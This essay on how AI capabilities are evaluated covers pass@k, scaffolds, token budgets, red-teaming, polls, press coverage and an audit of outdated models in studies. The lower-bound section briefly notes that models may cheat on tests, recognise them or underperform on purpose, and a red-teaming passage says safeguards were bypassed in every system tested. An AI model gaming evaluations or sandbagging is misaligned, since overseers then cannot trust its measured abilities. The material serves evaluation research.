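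A high pass@k is also of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt was right. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a very small model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27 per cent of the time. At least one of the 256 answers was right for 88 per cent of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45 per cent, so choosing by vote achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. On some problems voting makes things worse. If 30 per cent of a model's answers are right and 40 per cent share the same mistake, the right answer will sometimes win a vote among a handful of attempts but almost never among a thousand.

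*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found the same pattern with larger models, and found that three methods of choosing an answer from the attempts stopped improving at around 100 attempts. It also reported that one model failed 10,000 times in a row on a school mathematics problem whose answer key was wrong.

Most real checkers are better than none but not perfect. Suppose the chatbot is right 5 per cent of the time, and a trainee who reviews its dates accepts every right one but also lets through 5 per cent of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts she would accept all 50 right dates and about 48 wrong ones. If the firm uses the first date she accepts, it will be right only about 51 per cent of the time, however many attempts it makes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general rule that a slightly unreliable checker does almost as well as a perfect one over a few attempts, but its results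 stop improving when the number of attempts is large.

Evaluators take pass@k seriously for computer attacks partly because an intruder knows whether he got in, so he needs no judgment to pick out the attempt that worked. By contrast, someone looking for the break date in a lease can't reliably check the answer without more or less reading the lease.

### Measuring the elicitation gap

The best-known measurement of the elicitation gap, now dated, comes from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that people have checked for fairness. With a simple scaffold, the model fixed about 33 per cent of them. The best public scaffold using a model of that name fixed 62.2 per cent. Pimpale and colleagues note that the leading scaffolds often contained knowledge of the benchmark itself, such as separate prompts for locating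 the fault and for writing a test, so some of the 29-point gap came from knowing the tasks. They also forecast a much smaller gap on a cybersecurity benchmark, probably because fewer people had tried to get high scores on it, so a small gap may only reflect limited effort to find a larger one.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that the advantage of the best scaffolds on software tasks peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. The advantage then began to shrink. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less, or whether scores were nearing the top of the benchmark and scaffold builders had yet to catch up with the newest models.

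Later comparisons on software tasks also found small differences. METR (2026) compared two of its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It measured time horizon, which is how long a task, in hours of a skilled person's time, a model can complete with a given chance of success. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, while Codex came out ahead in only 14.5 per cent for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

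The products may have done no better because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that, with the same model, the choice of scaffold changed success rates by at most 8 percentage points but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to forty.

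The choice of scaffold still makes a large difference to some models' scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on questions that required web searches, file reading and several steps of work. Each model ran in three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop and two that began with a written plan. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference on the harder questions was 28 points. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold, but the results contradicted this.

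Several things make the 28 points hard to interpret. A software fault stopped many of Opus's attempts in the two planning scaffolds, and the gap is 28 points without those attempts but 14 if they count as failures. The plain loop used a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of its poor result. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan probably helps less when the model already plans for itself, as it does in most current products. The best of three scores will also beat the worst by a few points through luck alone, which could account for much of GPT-5.5's gap.

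So in software, anyone who uses a current coding product already has most of what a specialist's scaffold could add in 2024. None of these comparisons includes an ordinary chat window, where a model may be unable to run the program it has written.

### Larger budgets

Evaluators also let a model do more work than casual testers do. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this extra work for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used one plain scaffold, raised the token limit well above the usual level, and let the models submit up to 999 answers.

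| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
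| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look tiny because their usual token limits are already high, but going from 1 million tokens to 10 million raises performance on them by about 25 per cent, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026). HealthBench's usual limit is low, yet raising it did not improve performance. AISI suspects that a larger budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and least where it gets little or no feedback. The gain on FrontierMath is based on only 12 problems.

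Some of these gains depend on the answer key. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to identify which one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most of the benchmarks. In half of the runs, the researchers also gave the model feedback after each submission on whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Someone with a question that nobody has answered yet would not have this feedback to give.

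The token limit matters much more for long tasks than for short ones, because a low limit cuts long tasks off first. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company's network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, the best models' time horizon (here the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time) is about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. In MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild an existing program from scratch. One model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

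Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones. AISI and the security company Irregular both found this when they tested models on cybersecurity tasks. Progress therefore looks faster when evaluators allow more tokens. For the past year's models, the trend in AISI's time horizons is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

The part of the elicitation gap that comes from clever scaffolds has shrunk in software, though perhaps not in other kinds of work, while the part that comes from large budgets has grown, at least for long tasks whose results a model can check. On such tasks, a person who asks a single question in a chat window will miss more of what a 2026 model can do than they would have with earlier models.

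### Expert red-teaming for dangerous abilities

Automatic scoring works well for programs, which either pass their tests or don't. It works less well for judging whether a model could guide someone through a dangerous laboratory procedure, so evaluators bring in experts. A virologist, for example, can ask the follow-up questions that matter and recognise an answer that sounds right but would fail in the lab.

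AISI has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023 and employs specialists in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It gives each model more than 280 unpublished questions in each of chemistry and biology, and compares the scores with those of people with doctorates, who got 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. The laboratory plans a model writes are scored from 1 to 10, and any plan that scores below 5 lacks an essential step. AISI then had some of the plans tried in a laboratory to see whether the scores could be trusted.

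An expert can make a system look more capable than it is by supplying knowledge it lacks. Testers can avoid this by giving the model to non-experts and comparing them with non-experts who don't have it. In one such study by AISI, the odds of writing a workable plan for a procedure with viruses were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a leading model as for those with only the internet. But carrying out a plan is harder than writing one, and in an eight-week laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without it.

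Red teams that test safeguards should be independent of the people who built the safeguards. Shah and colleagues recommend a separate team, either inside or outside the company, so that both groups don't overlook the same weakness. Testers can also measure how much time experts need to get past the safeguards. AISI has found a way past them in every system it has tested, but for certain malicious requests, doing so took 40 times as much expert effort with one model as with another released six months earlier.

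Readers have to take much of the published results on trust. AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks because they could help the people it is worried about. Outside evaluators also rely on information from developers. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it concluded that further development would pose a low risk of the kinds it examined if existing trends continued. It based this conclusion partly on its own tests and partly on what OpenAI told it, including how well the company had elicited the model's abilities.

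### Why the result is still a lower bound

Money and time limit even careful testing. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adjusting scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of time horizons, and did less for the others. A foreign intelligence service with a stolen model could spend years on the same work. When AISI tested ten models on its shorter cybersecurity tasks, all ten success rates were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens, so a higher limit would have produced higher scores.

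Ordinary mistakes in testing software mostly make models seem less capable than they are. METR's scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and METR found this only by reading the runs in which Codex or Claude Code had done surprisingly badly. An evaluator who expected the model to fail might not have read those runs. A model may also recognise a test, or do worse in it than it could.

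A test can overstate a model's ability if the model passes by cheating, so METR screens its runs and has a person review the suspicious ones. Once evaluators have removed such cases, the remaining errors mostly make the model look weaker than it is. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

### The objection that nobody uses such a system

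The property manager will never run her chatbot fifty times on a lease or pay for 50 million tokens. A critic could fairly say that the system performs this well only in the specialist's tests, and that the firm would be foolish to plan around the result. This objection is strongest when the scaffold contains hints about the test, as the best scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified did, because users' problems don't come with such hints.

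This argument is weaker where the extra ability comes from spending more. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on networks, models did up to 59 per cent better, and the operator needed no particular skill. A determined user cares about the cost of a success. If an attempt costs £20 and one in fifty works, a success costs £1,000 on average, provided that the user can tell which attempt worked and the failures do him no harm. At that price, someone who wants to know the break date in a lease would do better to ask a solicitor, but a thief who wants a company's payroll might think it cheap. The calculation changes if each failure risks alerting the company or takes a month of laboratory work.

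The other reply is that ordinary products catch up. The price of a token tends to fall, and developers build earlier special techniques into new models. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a score of 80.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.6 with one attempt at each problem, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed the best public scaffold to reach 62.2 per cent. Most of that improvement presumably came from a better model rather than better tools. But catching up can take a while. In AISI's records up to late 2025, the newest model in a simple scaffold had never matched the best agent built on the previous generation. A heavily elicited result is therefore a poor forecast of what the next release will do for a casual user, though it may be a reasonable forecast for a release or two after that.

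Evaluators can partly answer the objection by reporting more than just the maximum score. AISI tries to match its elicitation to different kinds of malicious actor, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish scores across the whole range of budgets, which would show what different users could do, from someone with little money to a well-funded group.

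Google DeepMind considers it an open question how much effort is enough. Shah and colleagues write that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

AISI is working on a partial answer: raising the token budget until the model stops solving new tasks. Under this rule, testers could stop early on HealthBench but would have to continue past 50 million tokens on the cybersecurity tasks. The rule doesn't help them decide when to stop looking for a better prompt or tool, because a month without a new idea doesn't show that none are left.

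## How capability judgments reach the public and policymakers

Hardly anyone with an opinion about AI has run tests like these. People go by what happened when they used a chatbot, what they saw in the news, or what someone told them. Officials who write rules for AI rely on these sources too, along with published studies, briefings and demonstrations. People tend to leave out the conditions when they pass on a finding, even when nobody is lying. Suppose the compliance officer reports that the chatbot got eight of ten dates wrong in leases with side letters. His manager tells the board that it gets most dates wrong, and a director tells a friend in the housing ministry that AI can't read a lease, which is a claim about every chatbot and every lease.

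### Personal use

Users see how a system does on their own tasks, but they often don't know which system they are using. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people realise. When he wrote, in April, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. He was responding to a post by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, that contrasted two OpenAI products. Voice mode stumbled over very simple questions, while the company's most expensive coding agent could work coherently for an hour on a restructuring job. Both were available at the same time, but someone who had only spoken to ChatGPT would have no reason to suspect that the coding agent existed.

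According to Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), Karpathy also thinks that many people let a single session with the free version of ChatGPT define their view of AI. He is giving an impression, not a count, but the polling company YouGov did find that 81 per cent of American AI users had free or basic versions, while 8 per cent had a premium subscription of their own. Among avid users, the share with free or basic versions was 86 per cent, so people who use AI heavily do not necessarily have the best versions.

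People also learn only about the tasks they try. In a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information, and 38 per cent of those with jobs used them for work tasks. A quarter or fewer mentioned other uses, such as medical advice or making images. Epoch AI and the pollsters Ipsos found that people whose employers paid for a subscription were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free versions. Those who paid for their own subscriptions fell in between. However, employers may buy subscriptions because their staff already have work for AI to do.

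### What people think AI can do now

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes direct questions about AI's capability as well as questions about fear and approval. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,122 American adults how AI compared with people who did various jobs professionally.

| Task | AI is better | About equal | AI is worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
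| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% |

The pollsters also asked about a date a decade later. The share who expected AI to be better than professionals rose to 57 per cent for translation and 44 per cent for software, but only to 34 per cent for scientific research.

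These answers are hard to mark right or wrong because the question didn't specify the conditions. When asked about diagnosis, one person may picture a free chatbot and another a hospital system that reads X-rays. They may also compare the AI with different doctors, such as the best one they know or whichever one could see them this month.

In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 American adults, 33 per cent said AI was better at thinking than the average person, 29 per cent said it was worse and 25 per cent said it was about the same. Opinions varied with the kind of thinking. On factual questions, 44 per cent thought AI was better than people and 18 per cent thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33 per cent thought it was better and 28 per cent worse, while on creativity 25 per cent thought it was better and 37 per cent worse.

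On all three, people who used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never used it to say that it was better. YouGov's article doesn't give the size of this difference. Heavy use may raise people's opinion of AI, or people who already think highly of it may use it more. Politics may also explain some of the difference, since Republicans were more likely than Democrats both to use AI and to rate it above most of the public figures on YouGov's list. The poll grouped people by how often they used AI, not by what they paid for, so it can't show whether subscribers think the systems are more capable than other users do.

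The same poll shows how easily other opinions get into answers about capability. AI came out 4 points ahead of the average person, but 13 points ahead of Democrats and 15 points ahead of Republicans. It would be odd for AI to outthink both parties by more than it outthinks the average person, so the wider gaps probably reflect supporters' low opinion of how the other party thinks. Fifty-two per cent said that AI thought better than Donald Trump, and 51 per cent said that it thought better than Joe Biden. Those answers probably reflect opinions of the two presidents more than opinions of AI.

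Workers rate AI's abilities lower when they are judging their own jobs. In a YouGov poll from June 2026, 70 per cent said that AI probably or definitely could not do their own job as well as they could, but only 56 per cent said this of most other people's jobs. This may be because workers know the difficult parts of their own jobs but see mainly the results of other people's. They may also prefer to believe that they can't be replaced. If the first explanation is right, it matters for policy, because officials who make rules about translators or radiologists are nearly always judging someone else's job.

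In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, described in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70 per cent said that generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. "Sometimes" could mean one answer in three or one in three hundred, so this belief doesn't help them much in deciding what to check. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred guidance on checking results.

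The polling company Public First found that Americans thought AI models were best at maths and weakest at sounding sympathetic. That ranking was nearly backwards for early chatbots. ELIZA could print that it was sorry in 1966, and chatbots built on language models wrote kind messages well before their arithmetic was reliable. The ranking is more accurate for the newest models, at least on maths.

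### The public and the experts

Two surveys asked the public and people who work on AI the same questions, though neither asked how well AI does particular tasks today. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 212 members of the public with 76 researchers and industry professionals. Of the public respondents, 74 per cent strongly believed that AI could not be creative, compared with 32 per cent of the researchers and professionals. The respondents came from email lists, social media and a website for exchanging surveys, so the percentages may not hold for either group as a whole.

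The two groups may also mean different things by creativity. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners are more willing to call a new combination of existing ideas creative, while others expect intention or lived experience. Two people could then agree on how good a model's stories are and still disagree on whether the model was creative.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about whether AI systems could have subjective experiences, such as seeing or feeling pain. The median member of the public put the chance that some AI system already had them at 5 per cent, and the median researcher put it at 1 per cent. The two groups differed more over whether AI would need subjective experience to do certain kinds of work. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist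 or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability in the survey for which a majority of researchers agreed.

This belief could affect capability judgments before anyone looks at a result. A person who thinks that therapy requires feelings, and that AI has none, will conclude that AI can't do therapy. Showing her successful sessions might not change her mind, because she could reply that they only looked like therapy. This may be one reason therapy came last in YouGov's 2025 poll.

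None of this shows that experts judge present capability better. In METR's trial with software developers, both the developers and machine-learning experts expected AI to speed the developers up, but it slowed them down. The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers' own.

### What a news report keeps

News reports usually give a result and perhaps one number, with the test conditions further down, if they appear at all. For example, the best-known result in the imitation-game paper that Jones and Bergen published in 2026 depends heavily on two conditions. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games when it had a persona prompt and the interrogators had five minutes. Without the persona, it won 36 per cent.

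In *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*, on the technology site BGR, Bradley (2026) explained that the sessions lasted five minutes, that the best results came from a young, introverted persona, and that the findings had limited application to real life. The headline omits all of this, as does the short description that the site supplies for search results and shared links, which gives only the percentages. The article also lists GPT-4o's 21 per cent beside GPT-4.5's 73 per cent as though both had been tested under the same conditions, but GPT-4o had no persona. Taking the persona away from GPT-4.5 removes 37 of the 52 points between them.

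In *AI has passed the Turing test*, an article in *The Week*, Rao (2026) mentions the persona in a picture caption. The other conditions appear in quotations from the researchers, who refer to "the right prompts" and "short interactions". Rao also quotes a description of the test as a way to determine whether a machine can show the same intelligence as a human. This description presents a result about imitation as one about intelligence, but Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well systems imitated people and how they scored on conventional measures.

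Two articles are too few to represent the press, and they don't show what readers came to believe. Lack of space doesn't fully excuse the headlines, since "Told to play a shy 19-year-old, GPT-4.5 passes five-minute Turing test" would be one word shorter than BGR's.

Failures also make news, but the number reported is a poor guide to how often a system fails. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and gives a ridiculous reply to one in a million, or 100 a day. If the company cuts the rate to a tenth, ten a day remain, which is still enough for people to collect and post. Someone who follows such posts would notice no improvement. Axios describes a camp of doubters who see AI as "glitchy chatbots and viral fails", a view that may come partly from these posts.

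*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), which discusses AI in public deliberation, uses the term "underclaiming" for understating what AI systems can do. Failures on adversarial examples can overshadow acceptable results in more typical settings, and a focus on current limits can hide steady improvement. It associates the opposite fault, overclaiming, with enthusiasts and especially with companies that sell the tools. Those companies also select their examples, so a reader who sees both kinds of story has two biased samples, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel.

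### Published studies and the frontier

A good methods section records the conditions of a test, but the abstract often leaves them out, and many people read only the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure this problem in *Frontier Lag*. They searched an academic database for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 and found 112,303 that matched their keywords. They then used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that had tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. Two people coded a sample by hand as a check.

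To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper,

gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the best model tested.

In the 12,668 papers where it could be calculated, the median gap between the model tested and the best one available at the time was 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). About one paper in six tested the best model available. The typical gap was 12.63 points in education and 3.09 in scientific reasoning. These figures are based on the date of the test, so they don't include any progress between then and the day someone reads the paper.

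The gap also widened by 4.07 points a year. Over roughly the same period, the best models improved by about 12.5 points a year, while the models researchers used improved only about two-thirds as fast. The most common model in papers from the first quarter of 2026 was GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

The size of the gap depends on assumed test dates, because only 18.4 per cent of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could examine gave one. For the rest, they assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. They then tried other assumptions.

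| How they dated the tests | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication, if the paper gave no date | 14.84 |
| 180 days earlier, if the paper gave no date | 10.45 |
| 365 days earlier, if the paper gave no date | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers that gave a usable date | 3.52 |

The last figure doesn't rely on an assumed delay, but the papers behind it may be unusual. Researchers who record the date may choose models more carefully, and medical papers gave a date far more often than programming papers. The figure is also close to the one for a one-year delay, which might mean that research takes longer to appear than the main estimate assumes. The typical paper was behind under every assumption, but the size of the gap is uncertain by a factor of about four.

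Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts generalised their conclusions to "AI" or language models as a class, with an uncertainty range of 47 to 58 per cent. The odds of this rose by about 23 per cent with each year of publication. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2 per cent stated in the abstract whether the mode was on, and 21.2 per cent did so in the full text.

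They illustrate the result with an invented study. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small model, with a plain prompt, no reasoning and no web search. In their abstract, they conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at it, and a doctor who reads both believes them. The researchers may still have reported their own results accurately.

Fewer papers had all three faults. In fields where a reader would expect a comparison with people, 8.9 per cent of papers tested a model at least 12 points behind, used weak settings or did not report them, and drew a general conclusion with no human comparison. A looser definition of the last fault raises the figure to 36.8 per cent.

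Gringras and Salahshoor stress that testing a model behind the frontier does not make a study wrong. Sometimes the older model is the right one to test, for instance because a hospital already uses it. They did not repeat any of the studies with a better model, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They also did not trace who read or cited the papers, so the audit doesn't show that any policymaker was misled. They found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind than papers with positive ones. That counts against the suspicion that sceptical findings come mainly from researchers who picked weak models.

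Evidence that an AI model could do a task usually stays useful to policymakers for longer than evidence that it couldn't. If GPT-4 could summarise a medical record accurately, later models probably can too, although there may be exceptions because AI capabilities are uneven across tasks. A failure by GPT-4 on the same task would be only weak evidence about a model released two years later.

The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor includes an illustrative figure, 0.12, that is easy to misuse as an estimate of how much of AI's ability a typical study detects. They started with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 per cent on a test of repairing software and multiplied it by nine factors, each meant to represent a shortcut such as testing without reasoning or tools. The result was 9.9 per cent, or 0.12 of the original score. Six of the nine factors are estimates, and multiplying all nine assumes that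 each acts independently of the others. Four of the factors, which alone multiply to 0.29, involve a change of model as well as setting. For example, the factor for scaffolds, 0.53, involves a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Part of the remedy is for researchers to state the exact model, the kind of capability they are making a claim about, and whether reasoning was turned on. Gringras and Salahshoor, who propose this, think it would take about two sentences. But if researchers put those sentences only in the methods section, people who read just the abstract will miss them.

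### Demonstrations and briefings

Officials can watch a demonstration for themselves, but they can't see how often the system failed in rehearsal. Suppose the housing ministry is considering a chatbot to advise tenants, and a company shows officials five leases that the chatbot reads perfectly. A chatbot that is right only 60 per cent of the time would get about twelve out of twenty leases right in rehearsal, and the company could show the best five. A chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time would produce the same demonstration, so the officials have learned almost nothing about which of the two they are being offered.

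They would learn much more by bringing five leases of their own. If the results are independent, the better chatbot gets all five right 77 per cent of the time and the worse one 8 per cent of the time. Five correct answers would then multiply the odds that the chatbot is the better one by about ten.

Rehearsal matters less when the question is whether something is possible. If an expert shows legislators that a model can break into a practice network, her earlier failures don't make the success less real, provided that she didn't supply the crucial step herself. They do affect how worried the legislators should be, because a criminal would have to pay for failed attempts too. A demonstration that gets past a model's safeguards also doesn't show how much effort it took. For certain requests, the UK's AI Security Institute needed 40 times as much expert effort with one system as with another,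 and an audience that saw only the final prompt could not tell which system had taken more.

Everyone who demonstrates an AI system to officials chooses which examples to show, including companies trying to make a sale and campaign groups trying to show a danger. Officials can ask either group how many attempts came before the one shown and who wrote the prompt.

Written briefings have to be short, so they leave out test conditions. On the AI Security Institute's shorter cybersecurity tasks, a higher token limit let the best models complete work about seven times as long. A minister who read how long a task a model could complete, but not the token limit, could misjudge the case that concerned her by a factor of seven, even though the figure was accurate. A one-page summary might also omit the success rate the figure is based on.

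### What testing bodies can supply

Government testing bodies can answer questions that personal use can't. For example, the AI Security Institute can use experts and laboratory trials to find out whether a model's plan for growing a virus would work, which an official couldn't safely do herself. The institute also gives similar tests to successive models, so it can show how capabilities change over time. A user's memory of last year's chatbot is a poor guide to that change, because her prompts and tasks have changed too.

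Policymakers have to take such a body's secret tests on trust. The body also depends on AI companies for access and information, which may make it reluctant to antagonize them. Companies have become less open in general. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, which reports that model developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 over that index's past two releases.

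The choice of tests is a further limit. A body that looks for dangerous abilities mostly measures the most a system can do, which is the wrong measure for many decisions. The housing ministry needs to know how often the chatbot would give tenants the right advice in response to the vague messages they write. A high score on a cybersecurity test has little bearing on that. The British medical trial, which gave ordinary people a model and scored their conclusions, is a better example for the ministry to follow.

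The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings together evidence from many groups and explains how strong that evidence is. It warns, for instance, that evaluators can rarely prove that a system can't do something, which would help an official who had just watched a chatbot fail. But the report can draw only on existing research, some of which tested old models, and its full editions come out about a year apart. If the best models continue to gain about 12.5 ECI points a year, then shortly before a new edition appears, their lead over the best models in the previous edition will be larger than the audit's main estimate of the median gap.

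### Whether officials should try the systems themselves

The case for hands-on use begins with the flaws in other sources of information. An official who uses a current model doesn't have to rely on headlines or abstracts, and she can see within an hour that an old claim no longer holds. In her own field, like the medical students who did well with a language model, she knows which details to include and can often tell when an answer is wrong. Experience should also make her harder to mislead. Once she has seen a slight change of wording alter a reply, she is more likely to ask a presenter how many prompts he tried.

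The case against relying on everyday use is that it can make people confident without making them accurate. The developers in METR's trial worked with AI for many hours and still mistakenly believed that it had saved them time. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a mismatch between what people know about AI and what they think they know. An official may also have a weak version of the system without realising it. Even if she has a strong one, her results will be a poor guide to what the public gets, because she writes clearly for a living and most people asking about a lease or a headache have less practice. Her use of the system at work will also not reveal rare failures or dangerous abilities.

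These objections are good reasons not to treat her experience as a measurement. They are weak reasons to avoid using the systems, since an official who has never tried one still forms an impression from other people's anecdotes. She can also improve on casual use with little effort. Before the company gives its demonstration, a civil servant in the housing ministry could take twenty old letters from tenants that she already knows how to answer correctly, remove the names, and give them otherwise unchanged to both the free and the paid version. She could then count the mistakes. If the free version got fifteen right, the true rate for letters like these could still be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. That range is wide, but she would know which version it applied to and who had chosen the letters.
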